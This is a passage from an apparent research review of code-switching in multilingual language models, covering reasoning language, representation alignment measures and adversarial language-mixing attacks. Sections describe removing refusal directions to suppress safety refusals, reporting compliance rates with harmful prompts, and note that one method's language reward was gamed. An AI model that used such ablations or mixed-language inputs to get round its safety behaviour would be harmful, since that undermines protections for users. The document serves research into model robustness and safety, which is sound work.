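| English | 48.1 | 50.3 | 60.5 | 66.2 |
| Korean | 25.6 | 40.6 | 31.8 | 67.2 |
| Mixed | 55.8 | 54.9 | 57.4 | 74.6 |

Reasoning in Korean roughly halved the mathematics scores. Reasoning in English avoided this loss, but Son and colleagues observed that models often mistranslated questions, especially those about Korean culture, and gradually strayed from what was asked. Keeping the Korean terms gave the best score in three of the four columns. Each score comes from a single evaluation, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

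Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, tested more languages and more kinds of training. They fine-tuned three reasoning models (Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-Reasoning and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B) in Amharic, Hindi, Igbo, Indonesian, Malay, Swahili and Yoruba. Each model trained on about a million tokens per language for each of six tasks:

- Native-language reasoning, which a program translated from English.
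- English reasoning about a question in the target language.
- Strategically mixed reasoning, which a larger model produced when it received a question in the target language. Lin and Jurgens kept only the responses that used more than one language.
- Synthetically mixed reasoning, in which a program replaced randomly chosen steps of English reasoning with translations.
- Translation of ordinary sentences into English, with no reasoning.
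- Translation of exam questions into English, also with no reasoning.

Not enough good Yoruba data could be generated for the native-language and synthetically mixed tasks. The models were tested on translated exam questions and on commonsense questions written by native speakers, each in a single language.

None of the four kinds of example reasoning had much effect on how the models switched languages. Training on ordinary translation had the broadest effect. It made the models switch less often within their reasoning, choose words with more accurate meanings, and change language more often between the question and the reasoning. In the four lower-resource languages, accuracy rose by an average of 1.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.1). Lin and Jurgens report that this gain was 3.3 points above the change in Hindi, Indonesian and Malay, which implies that accuracy in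 those three languages fell by about 1.6 points.

The comparison between reasoning and translation is not quite fair because a translated sentence is far shorter than a chain of reasoning, so a million tokens contains many more translation examples. Lin and Jurgens left the number of examples out of their statistical model of switching habits because it correlated too closely with task type. Some of translation's apparent advantage may come from having more examples.

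Lin and Jurgens's results also seem to conflict with those of Son and colleagues, who found that example reasoning made a large difference. The starting models may explain this. Lin and Jurgens began with models that already had an established way of reasoning, and a million tokens may be too little to change it. Son and colleagues used much more data to train ordinary instruction-tuned models to reason at length.

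Lin and Jurgens also analyzed about 80,000 responses from the original and fine-tuned models. The odds of a correct answer were about 54% higher when the reasoning was mainly in English than when it was mainly in the language of the question. Accurate word choice was also associated with correct answers, while frequent switching and fluent mixing were associated with slightly more errors. These are correlations, but they suggest that mixed reasoning does not have to sound natural to be useful.

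### Using mixed reasoning as a bridge

Reasoning in English can improve a model's answers, but someone who asks a question in Thai may not be able to check that reasoning. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, therefore used mixed-language reasoning as a temporary stage. Their method starts with reasoning mostly in English and gradually increases the share of the target language until almost no English is left.

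They measure progress with step-level language consistency (SLC), treating each line as one step. If a chain of reasoning $T$ has $n_L$ steps in the target language $L$ and $n_{\text{other}}$ steps in other languages, then

$$\mathrm{SLC}(T,L)=\frac{n_L}{n_L+n_{\text{other}}}.$$

Lines that contain only formulas don't count. A ten-line solution with six lines in Thai, two in English and two of pure algebra would score $6/8 = 75\%$.

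Training used French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai, and had three parts:

1. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 500,000 English reasoning examples and 50,000 mixed ones. To make the mixed examples, a small translation model translated 30% of the lines in English reasoning.
2. The model then practised on translated mathematics problems through reinforcement learning. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, or 1.1 if its SLC reached a threshold $\tau$. A wrong answer earned 0.1, and a repetitive or badly formatted one earned nothing.
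3. The threshold started at 10%. Every 40 updates, it rose by ten percentage points if at least 90% of the correct, well-formatted responses had reached it. The maximum was 95%.

The language bonus is small enough that a correct answer in English always receives a higher reward than a wrong one in Thai. The rising threshold is a form of curriculum learning.

The main measure is the share of responses that are correct and have an SLC of at least 90%. The table gives averages for the five languages on MMATH, a set of competition problems, and on the mathematics questions of MMLU-ProX. The models are Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base.

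| Training | MMATH, 4B | MMATH, 8B | MMLU-ProX, 4B | MMLU-ProX, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on target-language reasoning from a stronger model | 6.9 | 16.6 | 9.1 | 27.1 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning with a bonus for the language of the whole response | 20.2 | 30.2 | 48.6 | 74.2 |
| M-Thinker, which also uses another model as a judge | 23.4 | 34.0 | 52.5 | 66.1 |
| Progressive code-switching | 32.3 | 37.1 | 71.0 | 77.1 |

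Progressive code-switching did best throughout but helped the larger model less. On MMLU-ProX, it beat the whole-response bonus by 22.4 points with the smaller model and 2.9 points with the larger one. Similarly, in the encoder results, mixing helped XLM-R less than the weaker mBERT.

Progressive code-switching moved the models' reasoning into the user's language with little loss of accuracy. The 8-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 38.3% of the MMATH problems across the five languages. When Wang and colleagues instead rewarded the model only for correct answers, it solved 40.0% but reasoned almost entirely in English.

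The gradual threshold seems important. In another version, Wang and colleagues kept the mixed starting examples but gave a larger bonus for every increase in SLC from the beginning. The model changed language quickly, but its accuracy was lower throughout training than with the gradual threshold, and only slightly better than with the whole-response bonus.

Measuring each line also made the language reward harder to exploit. M-Thinker's supposedly Thai reasoning was sometimes full of English and Chinese, and a language detector labelled one such response as Thai with a probability above 99.999%. With a lenient SLC requirement of 80%, M-Thinker scored 38.2% on MMATH, slightly above the 37.9% for progressive code-switching. With a requirement of 95%, M-Thinker's score fell to 22.9% and progressive code-switching's to 34.3%. A response could still get around the line-by-line measure if its English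 were packed into one very long line, but Wang and colleagues checked the longest line of each response and found mixed language in less than 2% of these lines.

### Gradual mixing without training

Some of the benefit of code-switching requires no training. *Gradual Code-Switching as Inference-Time Cross-Lingual Representational Alignment for LLMs* describes a prompt with five worked examples, each giving a question in five versions. The first version is entirely in the target language, the next three contain about 25%, 50% and 75% English, and the last is entirely in English. The prompt then has the model translate the new question gradually in the same way, think in English, and answer.

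The researchers tested four large models on Global MMLU, a multilingual set of exam questions. The table shows accuracy for Qwen3-32B. The worked examples were in French, Korean or Yoruba, not Swahili or Telugu.

| Prompt | French, Korean and Yoruba | Swahili and Telugu |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 68.6% | 39.4% |
| Five examples in the target language | 72.0% | 38.7% |
| Five examples in both languages, unmixed | 72.7% | 41.4% |
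| Instruction to translate into English first | 74.5% | 42.0% |
| Gradual mixing, with examples and instruction | 76.8% | 46.0% |

Gradual mixing raised accuracy in the three target languages by 8.2 points over the bare question, but a simple instruction to translate first raised it by 5.9 points. In Swahili and Telugu, however, most of the improvement appeared only with gradual mixing. English accuracy hardly changed under any prompt.

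The quality of the examples mattered only moderately. Examples from GPT-5 gave 76.8%, those Qwen3-32B wrote for itself gave 76.7%, and those from a program that swapped nouns using a dictionary gave 75.2%. However, the method uses more tokens per question. The average prompt grew from 87 tokens to 1,265, and the average response from about 5 to 182.

The study also included MBBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias that doesn't involve refusing anything. Spanish accuracy was slightly higher with gradual mixing (90.5%) than with the translation instruction (90.1%).

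These results suggest that helping a model understand a question does not require updating its weights. The prompt's 2.3-point advantage over translation is similar to the 0.8 to 3.0 points that Park and colleagues gained over translated training questions. Both methods may mainly help a model use knowledge it already has. The comparison is rough, however, because Qwen3-32B is about ten times larger than the models Park and colleagues trained, and neither study tried both methods on the same model.

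Changing a model's reasoning language with a prompt is harder. When Wang and colleagues instructed the standard Qwen3-8B to reason in the language of the question, only about 11% of its steps on MMATH were in that language. Starting its reasoning with a word in the target language raised the share to about 95%, but only 22.2% of the responses were both correct and in the right language, compared with 37.1% after progressive training. The limit on response length probably lowered the standard model's accuracy, since it solved only about 24% of the problems even in English.

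## Measurements of representations inside models

Researchers compare the vectors a model computes for sentences and their translations to test whether training on code-switched text makes the model represent different languages more similarly.

### Measures of alignment

The simplest measure to interpret is bitext retrieval precision, or P@1. It is the share of sentences whose nearest neighbour in the other language is their own translation, which is the same as the share that pass the test for weak alignment. Suppose a model gives these cosine similarities for three English sentences and their German translations:

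| | Der Hund bellte | Der Hund schlief | Es regnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dog barked | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| The dog slept | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| It is raining | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.60 |

Along each row, the nearest German sentence is always "Der Hund schlief", which is the right translation only once, so P@1 from English to German is 33%. Down each column, the nearest English sentence is always the right translation, so P@1 from German to English is 100%. The average is 67%.

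"Der Hund schlief" is a hub, a vector that lies near almost everything. Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, met the same problem when they matched words across languages. Their correction, cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS), lowers the scores of vectors in crowded regions. For an English vector $x$ and a German vector $y$,

$$\mathrm{CSLS}(x,y) = 2\cos(x,y) - r_G(x) - r_E(y),$$

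where $r_G(x)$ is the average cosine between $x$ and its $k$ nearest German vectors, and $r_E(y)$ is the average between $y$ and its $k$ nearest English ones. With $k=2$, "The dog barked" has an average of 0.71, "Der Hund bellte" 0.60 and "Der Hund schlief" 0.76. The correct pair now scores $1.40 - 0.71 - 0.60 = 0.09$ and the wrong one $1.44 - 0.71 - 0.76 = -0.03$. "It is raining" also finds its translation, and P@1 rises to 100% in both directions.

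Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues (2024), in *MEXA*, use a stricter count without this correction. If $c_{ij}$ is the cosine between sentence $i$ in one language and sentence $j$ in English, the MEXA score for $n$ sentence pairs is

$$\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left(c_{ii} > \max_{j \neq i}\{c_{ij}, c_{ji}\}\right),$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A pair counts only if its similarity is the highest in both its row and its column. In the example only "The dog slept" passes, so MEXA is 0.33. The score is calculated for each layer of the model and then averaged, or the highest layer is taken.

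Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how well the similarities among the English sentences agree with those among the German sentences. For example, it depends on whether "The dog barked" is closer to "The dog slept" than to "It is raining" in both languages. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains that rotating all the German vectors together, or stretching them by the same factor, doesn't change CKA. German could therefore lie in a different region from English and have a high CKA even though retrieval, which matches individual sentences, fails. The usual estimate of CKA can also be too high when the sample is limited, according to *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026).

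Researchers disagree about how well these measures predict performance. Kargaran and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.90 between MEXA and multiple-choice test scores across nine models. Some of this correlation probably reflects the amount of training text, since a model that has seen little of a language tends to align it poorly and answer badly in it. Idris, Mitra and Eiselen (2026), in *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?*, found much weaker correlations in 816 transfer experiments with African languages. Within each model and task, the average rank correlation with transfer was 0.40 for P@1 and 0.10 for CKA.

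Comparing different models can reverse the relationship between alignment and transfer. Idris and colleagues also measured how much more similar true translations are than sentence pairs in general. For recognising names, a larger gap correlated with better transfer within each of their three encoders (0.37 to 0.60), but the correlation was −0.18 when they pooled all three. The encoder with the largest average gap had the lowest average score. Code-switching experiments also compare alignment across models, so they face the same risk, although models that differ only in their training text are easier to compare than three separately developed encoders.

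Alignment with English also helps only if the model is good at the task in English. Llama 2 had about twice the average MEXA score of OLMo 1.7, a model of similar size, but answered fewer non-English reading questions correctly (30% against 36%). In English, it answered 48% correctly, compared with OLMo's 77%. By the same reasoning, good alignment could not make a chatbot refuse reliably in Hausa if it did not refuse reliably in English.

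### Alignment in the BabyLM models

Rooryck and colleagues measured retrieval in their small English, Dutch and Chinese models with 997 translated sentences. They averaged the vectors of each sentence's tokens, applied CSLS with $k=10$, and averaged P@1 over both directions and layers 6 to 11. A random guess would be right about 0.1% of the time. None of the test sentences mixed languages.

| Training text | English-Dutch | English-Chinese | Dutch-Chinese |
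|---|---|---|---|
| Unmixed, shuffled | 78.5% | 5.4% | 4.5% |
| Unmixed, curriculum | 79.0% | 5.5% | 4.5% |
| Words and sentences mixed, shuffled | 88.8% | 65.5% | 54.5% |
| Words and sentences mixed, curriculum | 87.5% | 61.4% | 52.5% |
| Words only, shuffled | 85.5% | 48.1% | 38.5% |
| Sentences only, shuffled | 86.1% | 46.6% | 37.4% |
| Full translations added, shuffled | 86.0% | 25.3% | 20.6% |
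| Word salad, shuffled | 76.2% | 4.2% | 3.4% |

Under the curriculum, mixing raised English-Chinese retrieval from 5.5% to 61.4%. Results varied by about a point between the eight training runs, so this effect is far clearer than the small differences in benchmark scores. English and Dutch, which are closely related and share an alphabet, were well aligned even without mixing.

The unmixed models were better aligned than the 5.5% figure suggests. For English and Chinese, they typically ranked the correct translation about 105th out of 997, whereas chance would rank it about 499th. Mixing therefore improved a rough alignment that already existed. CKA hardly reflects the improvement. At the layer where the mixed models retrieved best, mixing raised English-Chinese P@1 from 7% to 68% but CKA only from 0.56 to 0.63.

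The alignment rose while the curriculum models trained on text that mixed languages by word and then by sentence, and it stayed high during the final ten passes through unmixed documents. A developer could therefore finish training on ordinary text without losing the alignment, at least in models of this size. The shuffled models ended slightly better aligned than the curriculum models, as measured by retrieval, but had lower benchmark scores.

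Word salad, which mixes in random foreign words, gave slightly worse retrieval than unmixed text, so putting two languages side by side was not enough to improve it. Rooryck and colleagues conclude that mixed text must be both grammatical and meaningful, but word salad damages both. They didn't test dictionary replacement, which would separate the two because it breaks the grammar but keeps much of the meaning.

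Full translations gave 25.3% for English and Chinese, about half as much as mixing only words or only sentences. The comparison is fairly even because all three versions altered about a third of the documents. A full translation supplies an equivalent for every sentence but keeps the languages in separate blocks, so alternating between them seems to matter. The languages apparently don't need to be mixed within a sentence, since mixing whole sentences worked almost as well as mixing words. The researchers used a different language model for the full translations, which may have affected the result. Shao and colleagues found that parallel documents improved a model's ability to translate far more than code-switched ones did, but translating requires more than similar sentence vectors.

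Finally, Rooryck and colleagues tested whether mixing aligned only the words that the program had inserted. For each word, they averaged its vectors over ordinary sentences, then ranked its translation among words of the same part of speech and similar frequency. Mixing improved the translation's median rank by 6.4 percentage points for inserted words and by 4.5 points, about 70% as much, for words never inserted. Some of the words never inserted may still have appeared near the other language in the documents with translated sentences, so mixing may have affected them through that exposure.

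Models trained with and without mixing had similar input word embeddings and differed most in their early layers. The computation after the embeddings might only have learned to cope with stray foreign words, but mixing also brought the representations of purely English and purely Chinese sentences closer together.

### MEXA scores and plots from SynCS

The larger pretraining experiment by Wang and colleagues also suggests that natural mixing improves alignment. Removing mixed documents from the training text lowered the Chinese MEXA score from 0.66 to 0.43, while the control model, which had the same replacement documents, stayed at 0.66. As with the test scores, missing subject matter may explain part of the drop. Much of the alignment remained without the mixed documents, whereas the BabyLM models had a Chinese MEXA score of only 0.07 without mixing. The SynCS models were about fifteen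 times larger and had far more training text, which may explain the difference.

Adding synthetic code-switched text increased MEXA, a measure of alignment with English, in every layer, especially the first and last. With added ordinary Chinese text, alignment built up more slowly from layer to layer, though the model's predictions of Chinese improved more. A model can therefore get better at predicting a language without aligning it as closely with English.

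Wang and colleagues also plotted the sentence vectors using t-SNE, which maps each vector to a point in two dimensions while keeping close neighbours together as far as possible. When they replaced English words or sentences with Chinese ones, the English and Chinese points became evenly mixed. Adding the Chinese in brackets produced no comparable change. Replacement also led to better test scores than brackets.

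Such plots can show whether two languages form separate clouds, but not whether each sentence lies next to its own translation. The clouds could overlap completely with every sentence beside the wrong neighbour. They could also be separate but well aligned, since retrieval only requires the correct translation to be closer than the other candidates. Distances between clouds on a t-SNE map are also unreliable, because t-SNE distorts them to preserve local neighbourhoods. MEXA is stronger evidence of alignment because it checks individual pairs.

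### Where encoders place mixed sentences

The BabyLM and SynCS measurements concern sentences in one language. In *Neither Here Nor There*, Mazumder, Pathak and colleagues (2026) examined where encoders place mixed sentences relative to both source languages. They assembled 21,139 sets of three matching sentences, one in English, one in Hindi in Devanagari script, and one mixing Hindi and English in Latin letters. The mixed sentences came from existing collections, largely of social media text, and many of the Hindi versions came from Google Translate.

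For each sentence, the encoder picked the matching version from 11 candidates of similar length, so guessing would succeed 9% of the time. Mazumder and colleagues tested mBERT, XLM-R, and versions that other researchers had trained further on mixed Hindi-English text. One version of each encoder was trained further on text in Latin letters, and another on text in both Latin letters and Devanagari. The table shows accuracy at the last layer, averaged over the two directions of retrieval.

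| Encoder | English-Hindi | English-mixed | Hindi-mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 54.3% | 48.8% | 32.7% |
| mBERT, further training in Latin letters | 32.9% | 62.3% | 26.8% |
| mBERT, further training in both scripts | 51.3% | 64.4% | 49.2% |
| XLM-R | 56.6% | 50.6% | 39.4% |
| XLM-R, further training in Latin letters | 21.3% | 68.5% | 20.3% |
| XLM-R, further training in both scripts | 84.1% | 89.7% | 75.3% |

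The original encoders matched English with Hindi better than they matched either language with the mixed text. Mixed sentences lay towards the edge of the representation space, weakly aligned with both languages but closer to English than to Hindi.

Further training on text in Latin letters moved the representations of mixed text closer to those of English but moved English and Hindi further apart. Mazumder and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between handling mixed text and aligning the two languages. Their results suggest that the trade-off depends largely on script. When the training text included both scripts, mBERT lost only three points on English-Hindi retrieval, and XLM-R improved greatly on all three pairs. But XLM-R's gains were concentrated near the end of the network. Averaged over all layers, its English-Hindi retrieval fell slightly, from 68.4% to 65.8%.

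Augmentation that improves a model's representations of mixed text does not necessarily improve its representations of monolingual Hindi, and may make them worse if the Hindi in the training data is written only in Latin letters. An evaluation that included only mixed sentences would not detect this decline.

Mazumder and colleagues tried to fix this by training the encoders on the matching sentences with an extra objective that reduces the cosine distance between the three versions of each sentence. In mBERT, this raised English-Hindi retrieval to 72.4% and Hindi-mixed retrieval to 52.1%. In XLM-R, Hindi-mixed retrieval rose to 47.7%, while English-Hindi retrieval fell slightly to 54.0%. Both encoders also classified sentiment and hate speech more consistently across languages. Training on the matching sentences without the extra objective performed competitively, so the parallel text may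 account for much of the benefit.

The encoders also gave English words more weight than Hindi words in mixed sentences. If this carries over to a safety classifier, a harmful request may be harder to detect when its crucial word is in Hindi.

### Whether a shared geometry carries refusal

Closer sentence vectors could make a model safer only if the computation behind refusals also works across languages. The BabyLM models cannot be used to test this because they were not trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. The evidence comes from ordinary chat models, which the researchers did not train on mixed-language text.

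These studies use refusal directions, the differences between a model's average vectors for harmful and harmless prompts. Removing such a direction suppresses refusals, and strengthening it makes the model refuse more often. Such experiments are more informative than retrieval scores or plots because they test whether a feature of the vectors affects behaviour.

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) translated harmful and harmless prompts into 13 languages and estimated refusal directions in several models. Removing the English direction also suppressed refusals in the other languages. Removing the German, Chinese or Thai direction had nearly the same effect, generally raising compliance with harmful prompts to around 90% or more. The directions for different languages were roughly parallel.

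But the same models were much less safe in some languages before any intervention. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.9% of the harmful prompts in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model has a common refusal mechanism but often fails to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones outside English, so the mechanism receives too weak a signal. They support this with silhouette scores, which measure how cleanly the vectors for harmful and harmless prompts separate. A score of 1 means complete separation, and a score near 0 means the groups overlap. Llama scored 0.50 in English and 0.22 in German.

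The silhouette scores fit the explanation only loosely. Llama complied with only 3.5% of the German prompts despite their low score, while Yoruba had a higher score of 0.32. Clear separation between harmful and harmless prompts is evidently neither sufficient nor always necessary for a model to refuse.

Yoruba was also the only very low-resource language in the study. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, therefore repeated the experiment in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The table shows the share of harmful prompts the model complied with before and after removing a direction estimated from each language.

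| Direction removed | English prompts | Belarusian prompts | Bashkir prompts | Tajik prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| Belarusian | 93.2% | 95.5% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
| Bashkir | 5.9% | 43.9% | 72.2% | 84.6% |
| Tajik | 33.2% | 71.9% | 88.6% | 92.0% |

Transfer was asymmetric. Removing the English direction eliminated most of the remaining refusals in Bashkir, but removing the Bashkir direction hardly affected English.

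High compliance in the last two columns is misleading, because the model already complied with most Bashkir and Tajik prompts. Ivanova corrects for this by calculating

$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}}{1 - c_{\text{before}}},$$

where $c$ is the compliance rate as a fraction. A value of 1 means that every remaining refusal disappeared, 0 means no change, and a negative value means that the model refused more often than before. Removing the Tajik direction gives exactly 0 for Tajik prompts, and removing the Bashkir direction gives −1.30 for Bashkir prompts. A model that seldom refuses in a language offers little from which to estimate a refusal direction, so these directions may mostly capture something else.

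Ivanova concludes that the Bashkir and Tajik directions do not reliably change refusals in any language tested, but that is too strong for Tajik. By her formula, removing the Tajik direction eliminated about 63% of the refusals in Belarusian and 30% of those in English. The asymmetry is still clear, since removing the English direction eliminated nearly all refusals in both languages.

Geometric similarity did not reliably predict these effects. At the layer used for the intervention, the Belarusian direction was close to the English one and had similar effects. The Bashkir and Tajik directions were almost at right angles to the English direction, yet removing the English direction eliminated about 80% to 90% of the few remaining refusals in those languages. The Tajik direction also had a substantial effect on Belarusian. The Bashkir direction was most similar to the English one later in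 the network, and the Tajik direction earlier, so cosine similarity at a single layer can miss a relationship that exists elsewhere.

Strengthening the English refusal direction lowered compliance from 24.7% to about 1% in Belarusian, but compliance remained at 41% in Bashkir (down from 88%) and 43% in Tajik (down from 92%). The English refusal mechanism can therefore partly influence behaviour in languages where the model rarely uses it. Strengthening it for every prompt could also increase over-refusal.

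These results come from one model and three added languages. Ivanova is not a native speaker of Belarusian, Bashkir or Tajik, and checked the machine translations using Russian and a background in Turkish and Persian. The model may therefore have complied with some Bashkir prompts because their harmful meaning was lost in translation.

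## Adversarial language mixing as a test and as training

Unlike the programs described so far, an adversarial program chooses its mixes to make a model fail. It tries many mixes of the same sentence and keeps the one that most misleads the model. Around 2021, researchers used this method to test multilingual encoders on ordinary language tasks and trained encoders on similar text to make them more robust.

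### Random and worst-case mixes

Suppose each of ten words in a sentence can stay in English or change to one of three other languages, which allows $4^{10}$ mixes, or about a million. If a classifier gets 1% of them wrong, it will score about 99% on random mixes but zero on mixes chosen by a search that always finds a failure. Even trying 200 random mixes would find a failure about 87% of the time.

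Training can aim at either case. Let $f_\theta$ be a classifier with parameters $\theta$, $x$ a sentence with label $y$, and $S(x)$ the set of permitted mixes, including the original sentence. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is large when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. Random mixing minimises the average loss over mixes drawn from some distribution $P(x)$:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim P(x)}\, \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x'), y).$$

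Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst permitted mix:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \max_{x' \in S(x)} \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x'), y).$$

The worst mix changes whenever the parameters do, so the program has to repeat the search throughout training, which is expensive.

### Tan and Joty's test

Tan and Joty (2021) built two search programs in *Code-Mixing on Sesame Street*. Polygloss swaps single words using bilingual dictionaries. To avoid wrong senses, it can discard any dictionary entry that doesn't appear in a full translation of the sentence. Bumblebee takes whole phrases from aligned translations and applies a form of the equivalence constraint.

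They tested four encoders that they had fine-tuned only on English examples. The table shows accuracy on XNLI, where the mixes put phrases from up to 14 languages into English sentences.

| Encoder | Unmixed text | Random mixes | Worst mixes found by Bumblebee |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R, large | 79.9% | 75.0% | 8.2% |
| XLM-R, base | 74.1% | 65.2% | 3.5% |
| Unicoder | 73.7% | 65.6% | 3.6% |
| mBERT | 65.7% | 59.2% | 4.5% |

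Random guessing would score 33%. The encoders scored lower because the search uses the correct label to look for mixes that they get wrong. Mixing alone lowered scores by only 5 to 9 points, so most of the drop comes from how the mixes were selected. Both drops are somewhat larger than the table suggests, because the unmixed scores are averages over 15 languages and the encoders do better on plain English, from which the mixes were made.

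In one successful attack, the first sentence was "We didn't know where they were going". The program changed the end of the second sentence from "where the people were traveling to" to "where les gens allaient" ("les gens allaient" is French for "the people were going"). XLM-R had correctly predicted that the second sentence followed from the first, but after the change it labeled the pair neutral.

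Bumblebee also lowered the large XLM-R's score on XQuAD, a question-answering test in which the model finds the answer in a passage. Changing only the question reduced its F1 score from 75.6 to 35.3.

The damage depends heavily on how many languages the search can use. When it could mix English with only one other language, the base XLM-R's accuracy ranged from 36% (Vietnamese) to 56% (Romanian). When it could mix English with Indonesian, Thai, Filipino and Vietnamese together, accuracy fell to 12.5%. Few people mix five languages in a sentence, so the two-language results are closer to real use. Script also mattered. Accuracy on English-Hindi mixes was 48.6% with the Hindi in Devanagari and 30.0% with it in Latin letters, which many Hindi speakers use online.

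### Code-mixed adversarial training

To avoid the cost of repeated searches, Tan and Joty proposed a cheaper method. They counted how often each language appeared in the successful attacks. If language $i$ supplied $l_i$ of the replacements, the program draws it with probability

$$p_i = \frac{l_i}{\sum_j l_j}.$$

For each training sentence, the program draws two languages, aligns the sentence with its translations, and decides with probability one half whether to replace each phrase with its translation. It makes nine mixed versions of every example and adds the original. The encoder trains on this larger set once instead of on the English set ten times, so the number of training steps stays the same.

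Despite its name, this method doesn't minimise the worst-case loss. It is random mixing with more weight on the languages that caused trouble.

The comparison below is for the base XLM-R. The "translations" model was trained on complete translations into the languages drawn for the mixes, with no mixing within sentences.

| XNLI test | English only | Translations | Code-mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|
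| Unmixed text, 15 languages | 74.1% | 77.3% | 77.1% |
| Premise and hypothesis in different languages | 66.1% | 72.0% | 75.5% |
| Worst mixes for the English-only model | 3.5% | 29.4% | 50.2% |
| New search, 14 languages | 3.5% | 7.0% | 12.6% |
| New search, Swahili | 38.5% | 50.5% | 58.6% |
| New search, Filipino | 37.0% | 44.4% | 49.1% |
| New search, Indonesian and Filipino | 24.8% | 33.2% | 38.2% |

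On unmixed text, models trained on code-mixed data scored three points higher than models trained only on English. Models trained on complete translations improved by the same amount, so mixing languages brought no extra benefit.

Code-mixed training did help when the two sentences were in different languages. The English-only model lost eight points in that test, while the code-mixed one lost less than two. Tan and Joty attribute the difference to the code-mixed model relying less on exact word matches, as Litschko and colleagues saw in their search encoder.

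The 50.2% accuracy on adversarial mixes overstates the newly trained model's robustness, because the search had chosen those mixes to fool a different model. When the search targeted the new model directly, accuracy fell to 12.6%, which is still better than 3.5% but shows that the model remained easy to fool.

The training mixes contained no Indonesian or Filipino, so the gains in the last two rows show some transfer to new languages. However, the test sentences were English with Indonesian or Filipino phrases in them. The experiment did not test monolingual text in a language outside the mix, because the training program could draw on all 15 languages of the unmixed test.

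### Intents and slots

Birshert and Artemova (2021), in *Call Larisa Ivanovna*, ran a similar test on requests about flights, using mBERT and XLM-R. Their program tries replacing the words of a request in random order and keeps each replacement that doesn't lower the model's loss. Each mixed request contains only one embedded language, because most people who code-switch are bilingual. The phrase-level version takes replacements from an aligned translation, and the word-level version translates each word separately.

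| Training data | Test | Intent accuracy | Slot F1 | Entire request correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven languages | Unmixed | 98% | 95 | 83% |
| Seven languages | Phrase-level mixes | 95% | 70 | 35% |
| Seven languages | Word-level mixes | 88% | 60 | 14% |
| English only | Unmixed | 92% | 88 | 60% |
| English only | Phrase-level mixes | 80% | 55 | 10% |
| English only | Word-level mixes | 77% | 48 | 5% |

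The models usually still identified what the user wanted, but often missed details such as the city or the date. The last column fell furthest because one wrong slot makes the entire request count as wrong. Word-level mixes hurt performance more, perhaps partly because they contained more wrong word senses.

As a defence, Birshert and Artemova first trained the encoders to predict hidden words in 29,304 randomly mixed sentences, then fine-tuned them on the task as before. Under attack, the share of entirely correct requests roughly doubled for models fine-tuned only on English and rose by about 15% in relative terms for those fine-tuned on all seven languages. Doubling 10% gives only 20%, far below the 60% on unmixed requests, so the abstract is too generous in saying that the defence keeps performance "at a comparable level with monolingual data".

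The defence made almost no difference to how the models trained on seven languages handled unmixed requests. In the English-only models, intent accuracy fell in Chinese and Japanese and rose slightly in the other languages, while slot filling got worse in mBERT and better in XLM-R. Birshert and Artemova thought the defence would probably help with real code-switching too, but they had no natural data to test this.

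### Worst-case noise and random noise

Two studies compared worst-case training with random training more directly, by changing word vectors instead of words. They allowed any shift of the vectors up to a small fixed size. The hope is that a classifier that tolerates these shifts will also tolerate the differences between English word vectors and those of other languages.

In *Improving Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer Learning via Robust Training*, Huang, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned mBERT on English and tested it on other languages. On PAWS-X, worst-case shifts raised average accuracy in the six non-English languages only from 81.7% to 82.4%, while random shifts raised it to 84.1%, the same as SALT. Neither changed the average on XNLI. Huang and colleagues argue that preparing for typical differences between languages works better than preparing for the worst ones because nobody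 designed those differences to fool a classifier.

Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2020) report the opposite ranking in *Leveraging Adversarial Training in Self-Learning for Cross-Lingual Text Classification*. They trained mBERT to sort English news reports by topic. The table averages their results over seven languages. For the mixed test, a program replaced every English word it found in a dictionary, which was between 32% and 52% of the words, depending on the language.

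| Training | Unmixed non-English reports | English reports with dictionary replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.2% | 86.0% |
| Random shifts | 73.5% | 87.4% |
| Worst-case shifts | 79.5% | 90.1% |

Here worst-case training improved accuracy on both kinds of text, without any mixed sentences in the training data. But Dong and colleagues tuned their settings on labelled examples in each target language, which a developer of a truly zero-shot system wouldn't have. Huang and colleagues used only English examples for tuning and averaged ten training runs, so their result is the better guide for that situation. The tasks also differed, and neither study shows which method is better in general.

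### What a worst-case score measures

For $n$ test sentences, worst-case accuracy is

$$A_{\text{worst}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{x' \in S(x_i)} \mathbf{1}\left[f_\theta(x') = y_i\right].$$

A sentence counts as correct only if the model gets every permitted mix of it right. This worst-case score is therefore a lower bound on average accuracy over mixes drawn from the same sets, however they are drawn. Tan and Joty hoped that it could stand in for natural test data where none exist.

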